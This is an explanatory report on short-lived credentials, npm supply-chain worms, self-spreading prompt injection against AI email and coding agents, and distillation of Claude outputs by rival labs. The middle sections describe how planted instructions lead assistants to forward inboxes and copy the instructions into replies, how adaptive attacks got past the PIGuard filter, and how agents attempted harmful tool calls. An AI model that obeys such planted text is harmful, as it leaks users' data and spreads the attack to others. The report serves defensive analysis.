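Attackers compromised TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript packages, on 11 May 2026. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that they published 84 malicious versions in six minutes by abusing the permissions of TanStack's own release process, without stealing any npm tokens. Outside researchers noticed after about 20 minutes, and TanStack said detection could have taken far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests.

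The malicious packages also had valid provenance, a signed record of which release process built them. As Unit 42 explains, the record was correct because TanStack's process had built them. Like a C2PA signature, it showed where something came from but not whether to trust it. On 28 August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious versions with valid provenance.

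### How long the leaked tokens kept working

The best before-and-after data on the reforms come from Wiz, which analyzed more than 29,000 online code repositories containing secrets leaked in the November outbreak. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reported that over 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked on 1 December. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* reported that over 90% had been revoked by 28 December.

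GitHub cancelled the classic tokens between those two dates, which probably explains part of the drop. But maintainers were also revoking tokens themselves. Over 95% of the leaked tokens for GitHub's own code-hosting service, which npm's reform didn't cover, had been revoked by then too. A coordinated clean-up can therefore cancel most leaked tokens within five weeks, but it is unclear from these figures how much the new rules contributed.

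Wiz found that credentials for AI services and critical infrastructure were still exposed. One likely reason is that the owner of a leaked cloud key usually has to cancel it, whereas npm can cancel every token of a certain type at once. *Keys on Doormats* found that owners can be slow to act.

A raw count of leaked secrets exaggerates the danger. The November leak contained about 400,000 strings that looked like secrets, but most were probably inactive. GitGuardian confirmed 2,463 distinct secrets in the ten most common categories. These were about two thirds of all the secrets it validated, so the total was near 3,700.

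### The worms of 2026

Worms continued to spread through npm after the reforms. In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported one that used stolen npm tokens, as the 2025 worm had. Later outbreaks were faster and, in some cases, larger. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) describes an attacker updating a whole group of packages in under three seconds. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) reports that the August outbreak, known as ChainDrop, produced more than 2,200 malicious versions in about four hours.

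| Date in 2026 | First or main target | Malicious versions | Time to publish them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | TanStack | 84 | 6 minutes |
| 19 May | AntV chart tools | 639 | About an hour |
| 24 June | Leo Platform | More than 20 | Under 3 seconds |
| 4 August | keyv and related packages | More than 2,200 | About 4 hours |

*Figures from Unit 42, ThaiCERT and Trent. The TanStack row leaves out later infections from the same worm.*

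By the end of 11 May, the worm that started at TanStack had spread to 169 npm packages. On 8 October, malware from the same family appeared in a package from Tensorlake, which makes software for running AI agents. Researchers flagged it within minutes.

These outbreaks show that worms can still spread very widely despite shorter token lifetimes. They don't prove that the reforms failed, because nobody knows how many outbreaks there would have been under the old rules. Attackers also published the worm's source code on 12 May, which made copying it easier.

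One remaining weakness is that some tokens can publish without two-factor authentication, an extra check that asks a person to confirm a login or action. GitHub allows these tokens because automated systems have nobody to answer the check. Microsoft found that the August worm looked specifically for them. A few days earlier, GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) had announced that these tokens could no longer create other tokens or add maintainers. That makes it harder for a thief to take over an account permanently, but the listed restrictions don't stop the tokens from publishing a new version, which is all a worm needs to spread.

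Some versions of the worm also made it risky to revoke stolen tokens. Unit 42 warns that the May malware could delete a user's files if someone revoked the stolen GitHub token while the malware was still running. Victims therefore had to remove the malware before revoking the token.

### Slow thieves and fast worms

GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can keep stolen tokens and use them to start a new campaign weeks or months later. There is evidence that attackers did this in September 2025, using npm tokens that had leaked in an earlier attack called s1ngularity.

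Suppose a thief steals many tokens of random ages and waits three weeks before using them. About 77% would still work under the 90-day limit GitHub adopted (1 − 21/90), but none would under the seven-day limit it originally planned.

In the copying model, expiry lowers R by shortening the time a copy can act. The example below compares a thief who makes one attempt a day, with a 5% chance of success, and a worm that makes 20 attempts in three minutes, each with a 10% chance. Both start with a newly issued token, and success means getting another working token.

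| Token lifetime | R for the slow thief | R for the fast worm |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.5 | 2 |
| 7 days | 0.35 | 2 |
| 15 minutes | Almost 0 | 2 |
| 1 minute | Almost 0 | 0.7 |

*Hypothetical figures.*

A seven-day lifetime is enough to stop an attacker who is slow to use a stolen token. The worm finishes all its attempts within three minutes, so a 15-minute token is no better against it than a 90-day one. At the TanStack attack's pace of 14 versions a minute, even a one-minute credential would have allowed 14 malicious releases.

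Shorter lifetimes do help against fast worms in another way, by leaving fewer working tokens to find. If a developer creates a two-hour token once a day, a worm arriving at a random time has a one-in-twelve chance of finding it still valid, which would lower the worm's R from 2 to about 0.17. With a 12-hour token, R would be 1. But a worm doesn't always arrive at a random time. At TanStack, the malicious code ran inside the release process, where it could obtain a fresh credential whenever the process ran.

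### Approval and waiting periods

Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, told Krebs on Security (2025) that npm should require a person's explicit consent for every release. He expected this to curb such attacks before they could spread. GitHub introduced an optional version in May 2026 (*Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). A release waits in a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. An attacker who controls the release process can still add releases to the queue but can't approve them.

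Waiting before installing a new version also works against a fast worm. Postman's infected packages were gone after about six hours, so a developer who always waited three days would not have installed them. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool, now waits three days before it proposes a routine update. Waiting lowers the worm's chance of success, however many packages it infects. But the delay relies on researchers or scanners finding the malware in that time, and it needs exceptions for urgent fixes.

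InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that some developers consider waiting periods a crude solution and would rather have authors sign their packages. Signing would help if a thief had an author's npm token but not the signing key. If TanStack's release process had held the key, though, that process would have signed the malware too. Approval and waiting seem better suited to worms that spread in minutes. GitHub has made some waiting periods automatic, but staged and trusted publishing are still optional and unevenly adopted.

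### AI tools as targets

The 2025 worm spread by a fixed routine that did not need an AI model to choose its targets. AI tools became more prominent in 2026, mainly as places for malware to steal from or hide in. Microsoft found that the August worm could add files to the settings of projects that use the coding agent Claude Code or the code editor Visual Studio Code, and that opening such a project later could restart the malware. But the route through Claude Code did not work in the sample Unit 42 analyzed.

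A settings file is an agent artifact that doesn't expire. If a developer replaces every stolen token but leaves the file in place, the malware may run again and steal the new ones.

AI-assisted programming may also lead to more leaked credentials. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025 and found that AI-assisted code leaked them at about twice the general rate. GitGuardian profits from concern about leaks. Its comparison also doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because people who use AI tools may be less experienced or work on projects that need more keys.

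### Tokens that outlive an agent's task

AI agents can use a large number of tokens, many of them for short tasks. Artis gives an example in which 100 agents each run 1,000 two-minute tasks a day, with a new 15-minute token for each task. Every token is valid for 13 minutes longer than necessary:

100 × 1,000 × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes, or about 21,667 hours a day

An agent would need more than 33 hours to do 1,000 such tasks one after another, so the example works only if each agent runs several at once. An agent that does one task at a time can finish at most 720 a day, which lowers the total to 15,600 hours.

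In the original example, about 900 tokens for finished tasks are valid at any moment, compared with about 140 for tasks in progress. Five-minute tokens would reduce the total time that tokens stay valid after their tasks end to 5,000 hours a day, and cancelling each token when its task ends would bring it close to zero.

The total is useful for comparing token lifetimes, but it can mislead when the number of tokens changes. If all 100 agents shared one permanent key, the total would be only 24 hours a day, compared with 21,667, but a single theft would give access to everything the agents can reach until somebody noticed. With 15-minute tokens that can't be renewed, a thief would have to steal a new one every 15 minutes to keep access.

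### What short lifetimes cost

A token can expire in the middle of a job. If an agent loses access after moving 300 of 500 customer records to a new system and can't renew its token, it has to work out which records it has already moved, or it may copy some twice. GitGuardian lists half-finished changes and repeated actions among the consequences of failed renewals, and notes that clock differences between computers can also cause problems near expiry.

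After npm's December reform, people who logged in on their own computers had to log in again every two hours. Gooding (2026), in *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens*, reports that npm extended the limit to 12 hours within days because so many users struggled with it. Some maintainers with dozens or hundreds of packages also had to replace expiring tokens separately in each project. This work gives people a reason to choose the longest token lifetime available or keep a permanent key in reserve.

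Short-lived credentials also make a service dependent on whoever issues them. If the issuer is unavailable for an hour, a program with a 15-minute token has to stop, while one with a 90-day key can usually keep running. In January 2026, npm's trusted publishing supported only a few release systems, mainly GitHub's and GitLab's, and could not publish the first version of a new package. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, did not recommend trusted publishing for critical projects at the time.

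GitGuardian suggests token lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for an assistant working with a user, 15 to 60 minutes for routine background jobs, and one to six hours for some stages of long autonomous tasks. These are a vendor's rules of thumb, not experimental results. For long tasks, GitGuardian recommends a separate credential for each stage, because limiting what each credential can do improves security more than setting its exact lifetime.

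## Scoped permissions for agents that read email and code

An agent whose token expires after five minutes can still forward its owner's whole inbox if the token's scope allows it. Scope matters most for agents that read material from strangers.

An assistant that can read a user's email, write replies and send them relies on a language model, which receives the user's request and the emails as one stream of text. The model cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions, so if a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the assistant may comply. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The email can also contain an instruction to copy the planted text into whatever the assistant writes next. The reply then carries that text to another person's assistant, which may do the same.

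### The Morris II experiments of 2024

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built such a chain in a laboratory and named it Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. They wrote their own email assistant, which stored a user's emails and looked up the most relevant ones whenever it drafted a message. They gave it 100 real emails from each of 20 employees of the energy company Enron and added the planted email to each person's store.

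An attack counted as successful only if the assistant looked up the planted email, copied its instructions word for word into the draft, and added private information from other emails. With 20 stored emails to draw on for each draft, attacks succeeded in about 20% of replies, and about as often when the assistant expanded a user's own draft. The success rate was lower when the assistant wrote an email from a subject line alone, because it looked up the planted email less often.

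At a rate of 20%, if every recipient used a similar assistant, R would exceed 1 once the assistant had drafted more than five emails with the planted one in its store. Many office workers send that many in a morning, and the planted email may stay in the store for years.

The researchers also passed the instructions along chains of 20 employees, assuming that each assistant looked up the email. Copying and data theft both worked more than 90% of the time until about the 11th step. By the 20th, the rate had dropped to between 40 and 80%, depending on how many other emails the assistant was reading. Among the models tested, all now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%.

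*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that Morris II showed the attack was feasible but did not spread through public email systems. Morris II works only if the application automatically stores incoming mail and retrieves it later. The private information was also visible in the draft, so a user who read the draft before sending it could have noticed.

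### Detecting copies by comparing text

Cohen and colleagues also built a guard that compares each draft with the emails the assistant drew on and warns the user if they overlap too much. In their test, it caught every copy and flagged 1.5% of harmless drafts. If one draft in 10,000 contained a copied instruction, the user would get about 150 false alarms for every real one. The guard worked well on new wordings of the attack but less well on a different collection of emails. Cohen and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt to it, and acknowledge that it may be vulnerable to them.

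In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a later public version of the guard in November to check whether an instruction still worked after its wording had changed. The planted instruction was to do a harmless sum, with a new number for each agent so that none could succeed by copying an old answer. Xiao counted the instruction as spreading if the next two agents both did the sum.

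With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 attempts spread, and the guard missed 8 of them. The guard also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, including every reply that quoted or reused a text in full at the user's request, but none of the 48 plain acknowledgements. Half of the legitimate tasks asked the agent to quote or reuse text, which is probably a far higher share than in ordinary email, so the guard would raise fewer false alarms in most offices. With a stricter threshold, the guard raised only 15 false alarms but caught only one of the 19 spreading outputs.

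No instruction spread with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so the guard had no benefit for that model in this test. It still flagged 98 of the model's 192 legitimate replies.

Xiao also gives a simple proof that no detector can solve the problem from the text alone. An assistant in two different offices could receive the same request, find the same phone number and write the same reply, even though only one office allows staff to share the number. A detector given only the text must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one. On 64 such pairs, a text-only rule got 64 of 128 decisions right, while a program that consulted the office's policy got all 128. A defence therefore needs information about what the agent is allowed to do.

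### Memory, skill files and shared documents

Agents can also pick up instructions from their own notes. *Zombie Agents* (2026) points out that common defences inspect text from outside, so they miss a planted instruction once the agent has saved it to memory. Skill files have a similar weakness. In an example from *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), an agent reads a file describing a setup routine and saves the routine as a skill. On later jobs it loads the skill and carries out a step that an attacker controls.

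Instructions can also spread through code. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration in which instructions persisted and spread through the repositories that AI coding assistants worked on.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether instructions can spread between assistants that never contact each other. Each simulated assistant had one user and a private memory, and saw other assistants' work only when users exchanged files such as reports. In the larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, one planted file infected 60 to 80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight steps. The researchers tuned the attack for each model, so these figures show what a determined attacker could achieve rather than the effect of a typical planted file.

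The main version of the attack needed assistants to send files to an outside server, which a strict limit on outbound connections would prevent. The assistants would then have to carry the instructions themselves, and they tend to lose parts of the instructions when they summarize and paraphrase. OpenClaw, the agent software used in the tests, has web access switched on by default and no list of approved public sites.

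Evidence of self-spreading through skill files is weaker. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a study of poisoned skill files that also tried to spread instructions through social media posts, but the instructions did not reach a second step.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) found that adding a warning against self-spreading instructions to agents' standing instructions gave at least somewhat general protection. Claude Sonnet and stronger Claude models behaved as if they always had the warning. This defence takes little effort, but it relies on the model choosing the right instruction to follow, and prompt injection can disrupt that choice.

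### Separate rights to read, write and send

The older security principle of least privilege gives each program only the permissions it needs for its current job. An email assistant that summarizes messages does not need permission to send them. Separating read and send permissions limits the damage even when the model follows an instruction planted in a message.

| What the assistant may do | What a planted instruction could achieve |
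|---|---|
| Read, write and send to anyone | Reach any address without the user noticing |
| Read and write, while the user sends | Reach people through drafts that the user sends |
| Read, write and send to people named in the task | Reach those people |
| Read only | Distort what the assistant tells the user |

Limiting what the assistant reads can also help. Cohen and colleagues considered storing only emails from known senders, which would give the assistant less context. This would keep out a stranger's first message, but it would do much less once the message had started to spread, because the next copy might come from a colleague.

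### Passing less authority to a sub-agent

An agent often gives part of a job to another agent, called a sub-agent. The sub-agent should never have more authority than its parent, and usually needs less. GitHub's tokens for connected apps show how a service can enforce part of this. Suppose a developer wants an AI coding app to fix a bug:

1. The developer installs the app and lets it read and write code and bug reports in 40 repositories.
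2. The app asks GitHub for a token that can read and write code in just one of them. The token expires after an hour.

GitHub won't give the token any permission that the app lacks, or access to repositories outside the installation. But the token gets all of the app's permissions unless the app's developers specify a narrower set.

Suppose the coding agent has a sub-agent read the bug reports, which strangers can write. The app can request a second token that only allows reading those reports. If a report contains a planted instruction, the sub-agent can't change any code, although it might still mislead the coding agent with a false summary. GitHub checks each token against the app's permissions, not against the other token, so the app has to make sure the sub-agent's scope is narrower.

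A type of token called a macaroon can enforce this itself. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions, but the next holder can't remove them. The service first computes a code s₀ from a secret key and the token's identifier. The delegation then takes two steps, where H is a hash computed with a key:

1. The app restricts the token to one repository by computing s₁ = H(s₀, "this repository only"), and gives s₁ to the coding agent.
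2. The coding agent computes s₂ = H(s₁, "read only") and gives s₂ to the sub-agent.

The sub-agent also receives the text of both restrictions. When it uses the token, the service repeats the calculation from its secret key and checks that the request obeys both restrictions. If the sub-agent deletes "read only", it needs s₁ to make the token valid, and it can't calculate s₁ from s₂.

### Checking every action outside the model

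An agent acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "send this text to this address". *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. Ordinary software does the checking, so a persuasive email can't create an exception to the rules.

Their example starts with a user who asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

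1. The first rules allow only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A language model proposes rules for reading the emails, finding the user's Slack name and posting there. Because these add permissions, they need approval.
3. Once the assistant has found the user's Slack name, Progent allows posts only to that name. This removes permissions, so it happens automatically.
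4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the assistant to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt. The assistant then posts the summary.

The model that proposes the rules might also be fooled in the fourth step and propose one that allows sending email. Progent compares the old and new rules with a logic program, which would flag this as an expansion that needs approval. In the tests, 6% of rule updates needed approval.

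CaMeL, another system from 2025, prevents untrusted text from changing the plan. As Xiao explains, one model turns the user's request into a program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and fills in set fields, such as a date or an address. The software running the program tracks each value's source and who may read it, and checks both when the program calls a tool. A planted email could still supply a false date, but it couldn't add a step that forwards the inbox. Fides, a related system, labels information and checks the labels before important actions.

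### Tests on AgentDojo

Researchers often test these systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated environments that include an office and a Slack workspace. It has 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. The main results are the share of attacks that succeed and the share of user tasks the agent completes.

In tests by its developers, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent remained about as useful. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared Progent with a newer system for controlling delegation between agents, and no attack succeeded against either. Under attack, agents using Progent completed slightly more tasks than those using the newer system.

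Attacks succeed less often against newer models, so such systems have less to prevent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on 20 combinations of task and attack each from AgentDojo's banking environment, and no attack succeeded, even without a defence. Its permission system still blocked seven harmful tool calls the models attempted. It also reduced the share of normal tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. With only 20 attempts per model, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

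| Test | Successful attacks without the system | Successful attacks with it | Effect on user tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, tested by its developers | 39.9% | 1.0% | About as useful as before |
| Progent, tested in *Bounded Agents* | Not measured in this comparison | 0% | Completed 60% of banking and 89% of office tasks under attack |
| Newer system in *Bounded Agents* | Not measured in this comparison | 0% | Completed 59% of banking and 87% of office tasks under attack |
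| Permission system in *aiAuthZ* | 0% | 0% | Normal tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% |

*Results on AgentDojo. The tests used different models and attacks, so the rows are not a ranking.*

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, which makes them easier to defend against than a person who keeps trying. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise the attacks after seeing which ones worked. PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions, had blocked all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the revised ones succeeded. Of the five defences that had kept the fixed attacks' success rate near zero on that agent, only Progent also withstood the revised ones. This is the best evidence for enforcing permissions outside the model, because it comes from a separate team and a harder test, though GPT-4o-mini is an old model.

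AgentDojo's task-completion figures can make a good defence look less useful than it is. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of the benchmark's attacks overwrite information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill it has to pay, so the task can't be completed whatever the defence. Filters can also reduce the number of tasks completed. In the same paper's results for GPT-4o on the original benchmark, adding a filter cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 61% to 32%.

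### The exposed Codex token

In December 2025, the security company BeyondTrust told OpenAI about a flaw in its coding agent Codex. Codex used GitHub tokens that were short-lived but had broad permissions by default, according to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*. Someone with access to a shared repository could exploit the flaw to steal the token of anyone else who used Codex there. OpenAI rated the flaw critical, made its first fixes within a week and finished the main repair in January 2026.

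The token's short lifetime did not prevent misuse, because an attacker could automate the theft and use the token before it expired, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*. The potential harm then depended on the token's scope. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) warns that the attacker might reach other repositories, especially at companies that had given Codex broad access.

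Developers choose which repositories Codex can access when they connect it to GitHub, as a setup guide from the university Chico State shows. One user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Agent unable to write to GitHub*, lists extensive permissions, with read and write access to code, bug reports, proposed changes and automated jobs. If a developer had opened 40 repositories to Codex and the task involved only one, a token covering all 40 would have exposed 39 unrelated repositories.

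GitHub's online coding service, Codespaces, has a narrower default. Its token covers only the repository from which the user created the workspace, according to *Managing access to other repositories within your codespace*. With such a token, the thief in the Codex attack would have gained much less, because the attack already required access to the repository. The thief could still have acted in the developer's name and perhaps gained extra permissions in that repository.

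A narrower scope could also stop such thefts from spreading. Suppose a thief can plant the same trap in every repository a stolen token reaches, and each trap has a 5% chance of catching another developer's token. If each token reaches 40 repositories, each theft leads to two more on average (R = 2), and the thefts multiply. Limiting each token to one repository reduces R to 0.05, so the thefts die out.

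Limiting scope would not have solved everything, because BeyondTrust found that an attacker could also misuse login details that some versions of Codex stored on the developer's computer. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's fixes included better input checks and tighter limits on token scope and lifetime.

### Routine approval and broad access

Permission systems often rely on a person to approve exceptions, and people who see many requests may approve them without reading them. Suppose each copy of a self-copying instruction produces an average of 1.2 new copies (R = 1.2) when nothing blocks it, and each new copy needs the user's approval. If users approve 95% of these requests, R falls only to 1.14. They would have to refuse more than one in six for the instruction to die out.

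Asking the user less often helps. If 6% of updates need approval, as with Progent, an assistant that updates its rules 100 times a day would interrupt its user about six times. Progent can also refuse all expansions of permissions automatically, but then the assistant in the example could not have finished Alice's to-do list.

That example also shows why useful agents are hard to restrict. The requests to post on Slack and to forward the inbox both came from emails. The difference was that the user had asked the assistant to follow Alice's list. If the user had said "deal with my inbox", it would be much less clear whose requests the assistant should follow.

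Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content an agent read determine its actions. They also note that people typically leave at least some details to the agent. A system that needs a clear description of the task will therefore work less well for vague requests, which may be the ones people most want help with.

This is a good reason not to expect one fixed set of permissions to suit every task, but a weaker reason to give an agent all its permissions all the time. A coding agent may need 40 repositories over a month but only one on a given afternoon. The remaining drawback is that the agent will occasionally be interrupted or blocked, such as when it first pays a new recipient.

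### Copied instructions in permitted messages

A planted instruction can also spread without breaking any rule. If a user asks the assistant to reply to a colleague, the rules have to allow an email to that colleague. The assistant may copy the instruction into the reply, and checking the recipient's address won't catch it. A rule against repeating text from other emails would stop some copies, but it would also block legitimate quotations and miss instructions the assistant had reworded.

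AgentDojo measures whether an agent carries out the attacker's goal, not whether it passes the instruction to another agent. Progent's 1.0% result is therefore evidence that permission checks prevent harmful actions, but it doesn't measure how far a copied instruction would spread.

Limiting which emails an assistant can read could slow the spread of planted instructions. In Morris II, the planted email reached new people because the assistant looked it up while writing to someone else. If the assistant could draw only on the current conversation, it would normally send the instruction back to people who already had it. The instruction would then reach new people only if someone forwarded the conversation or added them to it. But the assistant would be less helpful, because it could no longer answer a customer's question with a fact from a colleague's email.

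The receiving assistant's permissions matter too. If it can only read and summarize, it may receive a copied instruction but can't forward it.

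## Model outputs used to train rival models

Customers who buy access to an AI model can use its answers to train another model, a practice AI researchers call distillation. Permissions can stop an email assistant from sending a message, but a company that sells access to a model wants its customers to get answers. In 2026, distillation became the subject of a dispute between American and Chinese AI companies.

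### Why answers make good training data

The model that writes the answers is called the "teacher", and the model that learns from them is the "student". The student usually gets a question with the teacher's answer, and training makes it more likely to produce each successive text token of that answer. A 500-token solution therefore gives it 500 small corrections. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the student attempts the problem itself and is told only whether its answer is right or wrong.

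An ordinary chatbot answer is already a worked example that a rival model can learn from, and a strong model can write millions of them far more cheaply than human experts could. The most valuable part is often the reasoning trace, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. A rival model trained on these traces can learn to imitate the intermediate steps on new problems.

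Most distillation is uncontroversial. AI companies distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI offers distillation as a service. The dispute is over companies that train on a rival's outputs without permission.

### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

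Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the labs got access through proxy services, which resell it using large networks of accounts. It linked the accounts to the labs through IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic noticed. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

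Anthropic's statement includes no reply from the three companies. DeepSeek's researchers had rebutted a similar allegation about an earlier model, as Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) recount in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September it had raised that figure to 151 million and named seven Chinese labs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives volumes for five of them.

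| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

*Anthropic's counts. The daily averages are approximate and treat "May to July" as three full months.*

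The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude and that MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Some of those requests contained confidential company data.

Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports US export controls on advanced chips, which it argues distillation makes a stronger case for. Outsiders can't check its attributions because the account records are private, but the details about staff and timing make the general accusation credible. On 8 September, US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, though the US government has its own stake in the competition with China.

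The exchange counts don't show how much the rival models improved. Labs also used Claude to grade answers and clean data, so some exchanges didn't produce answers for a student model to imitate. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

### Terms that forbid training on outputs

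AI companies' terms commonly forbid customers from training competing models on outputs. Anthropic says the February campaigns broke its terms, but suing would be difficult. A company has to find out who was behind an account with a false name and a stolen credit card, and then probably pursue them in a foreign court. Someone who buys transcripts from a data vendor may never have agreed to the terms. Copyright is a doubtful fallback, because US law protects only works with a human author.

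Anthropic enforces its terms mainly by closing accounts. The February statement lists better detection, stricter account checks and sharing information with other companies, but no lawsuit.

The terms probably have more effect on people who use their own names. A university group that wants to train a small model on Claude's answers is easy to find and has a reputation to lose, so it is likely to ask permission or drop the project. A proxy network can ignore the terms until it loses its accounts.

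### How many accounts a buyer needs

A cap on queries limits how much one account can collect. Like WhatsApp's cap on forwarding, it doesn't stop someone from using several accounts.

Suppose a buyer wants a million answers within 30 days. The number of accounts needed is

accounts = answers wanted / (daily cap × days each account lasts)

| Daily cap per account | Accounts needed if none is banned | Accounts needed if each lasts one day | Time needed if the service links all accounts and applies one cap |
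|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 | 1,000 | 2.7 years |
| 100 | 334 | 10,000 | 27 years |
| 10 | 3,334 | 100,000 | 274 years |

Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Even if each account were limited to 10 answers a day, which would make Claude useless for most programmers, the network could collect a million answers in five days. If Anthropic recognized all the accounts as one customer and limited that customer to 1,000 answers a day, collecting a million would take nearly three years.

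Real campaigns also show the limits of capping each account's daily use. At its peak, Alibaba's operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A daily cap of 100 exchanges per account would have forced it to find about 30,000 accounts to sustain that volume. But Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day, so no cap tolerable to ordinary users would have affected it.

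Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organization instead of banning them one by one. Shared payment methods and synchronized requests can reveal a network of accounts, but proxy services mix distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic, and some requests come through API keys stolen from legitimate companies. An honest business whose app sends thousands of similar requests could also look like a distiller.

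Banning accounts quickly helps even when linking them fails, because each account is active for less time. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

Identity checks make it harder to replace banned accounts. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts whose holders don't provide it. It also tightened checks for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because fraudsters used these routes most. Students, researchers and small companies therefore bear much of the inconvenience.

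### Withholding the reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. A test by Anthropic suggests that summaries are less useful for training other models. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before distillation, it is hard to tell whether the 8.6-point difference is most of the benefit of training on full traces or a small part of it.

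Javaheri and colleagues at the University of Oxford and two German research institutes argue that that comparison also stops too early, because a serious competitor would follow distillation with reinforcement learning. They say researchers should test defences after both. In their experiments on small models, using both methods worked better than using either alone.

Distillation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Distillation increased the number of problems a student model could solve at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning increased how often it succeeded on the first. For example, a distilled student with a 2% chance of solving a problem per attempt will almost always fail if it gets only one. In 100 attempts, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and reinforcement learning can build on that success.

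After reinforcement learning, students that had learned from material based on summaries improved about as much as students that had learned from full traces. Javaheri and colleagues also tested the approach on outputs from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and told the three companies before publishing. The researchers conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. The students they trained with reinforcement learning had at most 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than a leading lab's models have. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt any defence tested only straight after distillation.

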